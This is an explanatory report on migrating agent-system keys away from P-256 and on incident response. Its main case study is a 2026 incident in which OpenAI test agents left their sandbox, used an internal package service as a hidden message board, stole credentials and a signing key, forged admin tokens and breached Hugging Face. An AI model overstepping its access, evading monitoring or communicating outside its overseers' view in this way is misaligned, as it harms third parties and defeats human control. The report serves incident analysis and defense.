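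Experts also disagree about how fast to move. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves are both affected, but *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that he later walked this back and told people to follow the NSA's guidance. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take important systems down. The worry is reasonable, because if an untested replacement for the login server's key failed, every agent in the company would stop. That risk is a good reason to rehearse the change this month instead of waiting until somebody publishes the attack.

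### Chrome's deadline as a mass reissue

Like Entrust's removal, Chrome's plan gives notice, and like eMudhra's, it exempts no existing certificates. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from March 15, 2027, visitors to a site whose certificate depends on a P-256 issuer will see a full-page warning, regardless of the date on the certificate. This is the right rule for a weak algorithm because an attacker who can calculate an issuer's key can also backdate a certificate.

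Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 affected issuer certificates, which belong to eight of the 43 companies that Chrome trusts. About 23 percent of all unexpired certificates depend on them, and Google's issuer accounts for roughly two thirds of those. If the web still has about as many certificates as Mozilla recorded in 2024, about 200 million will need replacing in 100 days, or two million a day.

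That rate is achievable because most of these certificates would need renewing by then anyway. Issuers have much less time than sites, because a 90-day certificate signed after December 15 will still be in use on March 15. An issuer that keeps signing with a P-256 key past mid-December will have to replace those certificates early. Some customers may already have 200-day certificates, issued since late August, that expire after the deadline.

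For now, Chrome will keep accepting P-256 keys that belong to individual sites. Garrett explains that issuers' keys are treated differently because someone who works out one of them can impersonate any site, rather than just the site whose key was worked out. An agent system should change its keys in the same order, starting with the login server's key, then the keys of agents that can delegate or pay, and then the rest.

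### The earlier timetable and what to change first

Organisations already had a schedule for replacing these algorithms because of the threat from quantum computers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the change, and in October NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan discourages RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, as *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains. According to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026), NIST will disallow them after 2035, and federal agencies have earlier targets of 2030 for establishing encryption keys and 2031 for signatures.

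The December findings have made that schedule out of date. Soghoian reports that NIST says it will soon publish a faster one. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

Valsorda would start with encryption, because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it later. A login token recorded today will have expired long before anyone can read it, but the travel company's payment key never expires. If someone decrypts the recording in 2029, the key will still work unless the company has rotated it. The company should switch its connections to post-quantum encryption first, then rotate every long-lived key that crossed the old connections.

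Many login servers sign tokens with ES256, which uses a P-256 key. If the suspected weakness in P-256 is real, an attacker could calculate the signing key from the server's published public key, without breaking in. Servers could switch to RSA or the larger P-384 curve as a stopgap, then move to ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard.

The size of ML-DSA signatures is a practical obstacle. At ML-DSA's middle security level, a signature takes 3,309 bytes, against 64 for P-256. Encoded as text in a token, it takes 4,412 characters instead of 86. A chain of five delegation tokens would carry about 22,000 characters of signatures, but many web servers reject request headers longer than about 8,000. Companies that pass long chains between agents may have to send them outside the header, or have the login server issue one token that replaces the chain.

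Hardware is slower to change than software. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256, so an agent that keeps its key in such a chip can't move to P-384 or ML-DSA. Moving the key to an ordinary disk would allow a stronger algorithm but make the key easier to copy. Garrett guesses that extracting a key from a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the weak key in the chip is the safer choice, but outsiders can't compare the two without knowing what the attack costs. The chips can also use RSA, which is slower but appears less affected. NSA advises buyers to require equipment with enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

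Adding a new algorithm does not protect a service that still accepts the old one, because an attacker will forge the old kind of token. The migration of each service is complete when the company has removed the old key and confirmed that the service rejects a P-256 token it would have accepted before the removal.

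## A response from start to finish: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, less than a week after OpenAI had revoked its agents' credentials and rebuilt the service they had taken over. OpenAI's technical report gives many of the times to the minute, so readers can follow what each revocation ended and what it missed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. They worked in closed environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also given them a shared credential for an internal copy of Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. From May, agents in various training runs and tests used the service to leave notes for one another. An experimental research model, which OpenAI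 had trained for persistence and never meant to release, was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

| Date in 2026 | What the companies withdrew | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | The agents' credentials for Artifactory, and the shared credential in new runs | The models, the test and other routes to the internet |
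| July 13–16 | The agents' access to Hugging Face, and the credentials it knew they had taken | The agents at OpenAI, and a signing key they had stolen there |
| July 20 | 22 administrator accounts, 311 repositories and the test itself | The research model |
| July 23–25 | The research model and models derived from it | One overlooked checkpoint |
| July 29 | That checkpoint | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

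### The June alert

OpenAI had warnings well before July. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. The company let the work continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

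The staff had confirmed that the agents were doing something nobody had authorised, but apparently judged it harmless, so further investigation of whether the alert was real would not have helped. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have helped, because it allows activity to continue only if staff can show that the alert was false.

Stopping the test on June 27 would also have limited the damage. Agents first ran their own commands on Artifactory on June 29, and OpenAI did not discover their administrator access until July 5.

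### Back on the internet in under 47 hours

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. While restoring it the next day, responders found altered settings and an unauthorised account, and at 19:50 UTC they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The company also deleted the agents' messages, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

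A rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed part of the service and restricted the requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The tests resumed on July 7.

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached a public website. They had gone 46 hours and 50 minutes without internet access through the rebuilt service, and the tests were not running for part of that time. By 16:01 the same day, they had a new message board.

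The three failed attempts showed only that those particular requests no longer worked. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and the agents found another. The rebuilt service still issued credentials too freely. On July 9 it gave agents year-long tokens without requiring them to log in. The agents' later attempts to gain administrator privileges failed, so the repair was partly effective.

The larger problem was that OpenAI had rebuilt the service but left the models unchanged. The agents that created the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings and communicating through improvised channels. Deleting the earlier agents' messages could not remove what the model had learned.

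The test had not changed either. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its developers had warned that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI could have left the unsolved tasks out when it restarted the test, with little effect on what the test measured, though it may not have known about the pattern at the time.

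Information also failed to reach leaders inside the company. Responders had identified the message board in June, but according to OpenAI, those responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that it existed or understand its significance. If they had known, they might have treated the outage as a problem with the models and kept the tests off for longer.

### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

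On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset. All 14 still worked, because neither their owners nor Hugging Face had revoked them. The agent posted them on the message board for others to use. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one program to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

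Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs what the agents did. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, beginning with the agents' activity at OpenAI on July 9. The last action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Hugging Face closed its own systems to the agents because it could not stop them at their source. OpenAI could have done so, but it did not yet know what the agents were doing.

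Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it had closed the original way in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, and it advised users to rotate their access tokens.

The precautionary rotation was important because the first list of stolen secrets missed most of them, and replacing only those on the list would have left the rest working. The agents had encrypted some of what they took but left the key in their own logs. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that decrypting this material revealed four times more exposed secrets than the first scan had found.

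The agents had also used Hugging Face's signing material to forge at least one token, so the company needed to replace that material too. Its July 16 notice mentions credentials, tokens and secrets but not signing keys.

### Rebuilding a third of the infrastructure

Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on the same day as the technical timeline. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, also reports this figure in his writing for SANS, a security training organisation. The July 16 notice did not give the scale of the rebuilding.

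The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the servers that looked like rootkits, which are tools that hide an intruder's continuing control. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* explains that the team rebuilt a system whenever there was any doubt. The team could do this only because Hugging Face had clean images to build from. Some of the rebuilt systems were probably clean already, but proving that a suspicious file was harmless could take longer than replacing the server, and a mistake could let an intruder back in.

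The logs were also difficult to read because they contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, repeated actions and commands with no apparent purpose. One person would need about 49 hours to read 17,600 actions at ten seconds each. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials that the intruder had touched, and says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial services. Their safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker, so they blocked requests containing real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on the company's own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

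Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. This makes sense even for the travel company, which could give a candidate model the logs from a drill and check whether it finds every credential the drill exposed. Asking a supplier to relax its safeguards during an emergency would be less dependable, since the supplier must first confirm that the request comes from a real responder.

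### The signing key in the cache

At 08:46 UTC on July 13, the first group of agents stole the key that OpenAI's Artifactory used to sign access tokens and forged an administrator token with it. They left the key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory's cache that agents could read without logging in.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found these files. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. They did not need to steal the key again or use an account the earlier agents had created.

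In Zhu and Wang's terms, the cache was a carrier, because it kept the first agents' authority available after they had finished. It was hard to detect as one because no agent had delegated anything to another, so a graph of grants would have shown no connection between the two groups. Neither suspending the first model nor deleting its administrator accounts would have stopped the second group.

Replacing the key between July 13 and July 19, and making Artifactory reject the old one, would have made the files in the cache useless. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the theft, so only a routine rotation could have done this. A daily rotation would have made the stolen key useless by July 14, though agents that could still run code on the service might have stolen the replacement.

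OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. The next few hours went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool detects unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | None |
| 14:43 | By this time, agents are reading 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
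| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the account created at 16:48 | 12 hours 52 minutes |

If the 30-minute rule had existed and applied to this alert, staff would have paused the runs by 12:33, or by 13:03 if notifying them had also taken 30 minutes. Both times are well before 14:43. But the pause would have had to work, and OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt tests across the company when it published its report in August.

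The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool, but a more hostile intruder could have tried to stop its alerts. This is a strong reason to keep responders' credentials in a separate store from everyone else's.

### The second clean-up

OpenAI's second response was much broader. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas for packages) that the agents had used for messages, and shut down six sets of programs that the agents had started. OpenAI also replaced the software on servers it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, along with its database and storage.

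On July 20, instead of restarting the test as it had before, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially denied workloads in that research environment all outbound network access. It cut off their access to Artifactory, then removed the service from the environment. OpenAI does not describe replacing the stolen signing key, but once Artifactory was gone, nothing in that environment could accept a token forged with the key.

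By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using models from the research model's family, and OpenAI had also locked down the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 29, staff found one more checkpoint (a saved version of the model) still receiving a little traffic and shut it down.

That checkpoint was found six days after staff had reported the family shut down, which suggests that OpenAI had no complete registry of which versions were running and where. OpenAI then moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys that protected them.

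OpenAI did not withdraw the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its normal product instructions and software could cut the rate at which the models compromised systems outside the test to less than 1 percent of the original. This supports removing the test conditions rather than withdrawing the model, although experiments designed after the incident may miss other ways the same behaviour could appear.

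The return to work was also more cautious than after the first clean-up, when testing had resumed the day after the rebuilt service came online. This time ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk security tests needed separate approval to resume. Each workload had to meet conditions for isolation, network access, monitoring and review.

### Two investigations of one incident

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and was asking as a customer whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

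Three days later, OpenAI's responders were examining files from an account that the agents had been using at another company to store stolen material. OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials replaced.

Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of those credentials in its response to the July intrusion, so both companies might have been investigating the same attacker. The overlap was not conclusive, because some of the credentials the agents had collected were already exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account, and two unrelated attackers were very unlikely to have all of these in common.

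OpenAI learned who had attacked Hugging Face from a routine request to revoke credentials. If OpenAI had deleted the files as soon as it found them, it might have lost the evidence. If Hugging Face had found the Artifactory address by July 17, the two companies could have discovered the link by exchanging technical details that day, before the agents regained administrator access on July 19. Companies can compare such details without sharing usable credentials, for instance by exchanging fingerprints of long random keys.

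### Gaps in the published accounts

The evidence for the July 19 events comes mostly from OpenAI's own account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and it invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, covering events from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower period, starting on July 7. By either account, the period covered ended before the different model used the stolen key and the second clean-up began.

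In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) considers the part they did not cover more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because agents took over part of OpenAI itself. That part is also more useful for judging a recovery. An outside investigator could check whether OpenAI replaced all 956 exposed secrets, whether any service still accepts the old ones, and how staff searched for remaining checkpoints. OpenAI's report does not give the number of secrets the company replaced, or make clear whether the family of models it shut down included the model that regained administrator access on July 19.

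The accounts of what the agents took are also hard to reconcile. Lee wrote in July that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder had taken no user data. OpenAI's August report describes agents downloading a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and reading rows from private datasets. The companies may define "user data" differently, or the investigation may have advanced between July and August. A Hugging Face customer who read only the July summary could have concluded they had nothing to check.

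The two companies also cannot establish who else obtained the stolen material. The agents put some production secrets and private data in public repositories, often encrypted, and a stranger could have copied the files before anyone removed them. Replacing a secret makes copies of it useless, but there is no comparable remedy for copied private data.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its methods after learning what the agents had done, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Staff had received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach, so the outcome would still have depended on whether they stopped the test.
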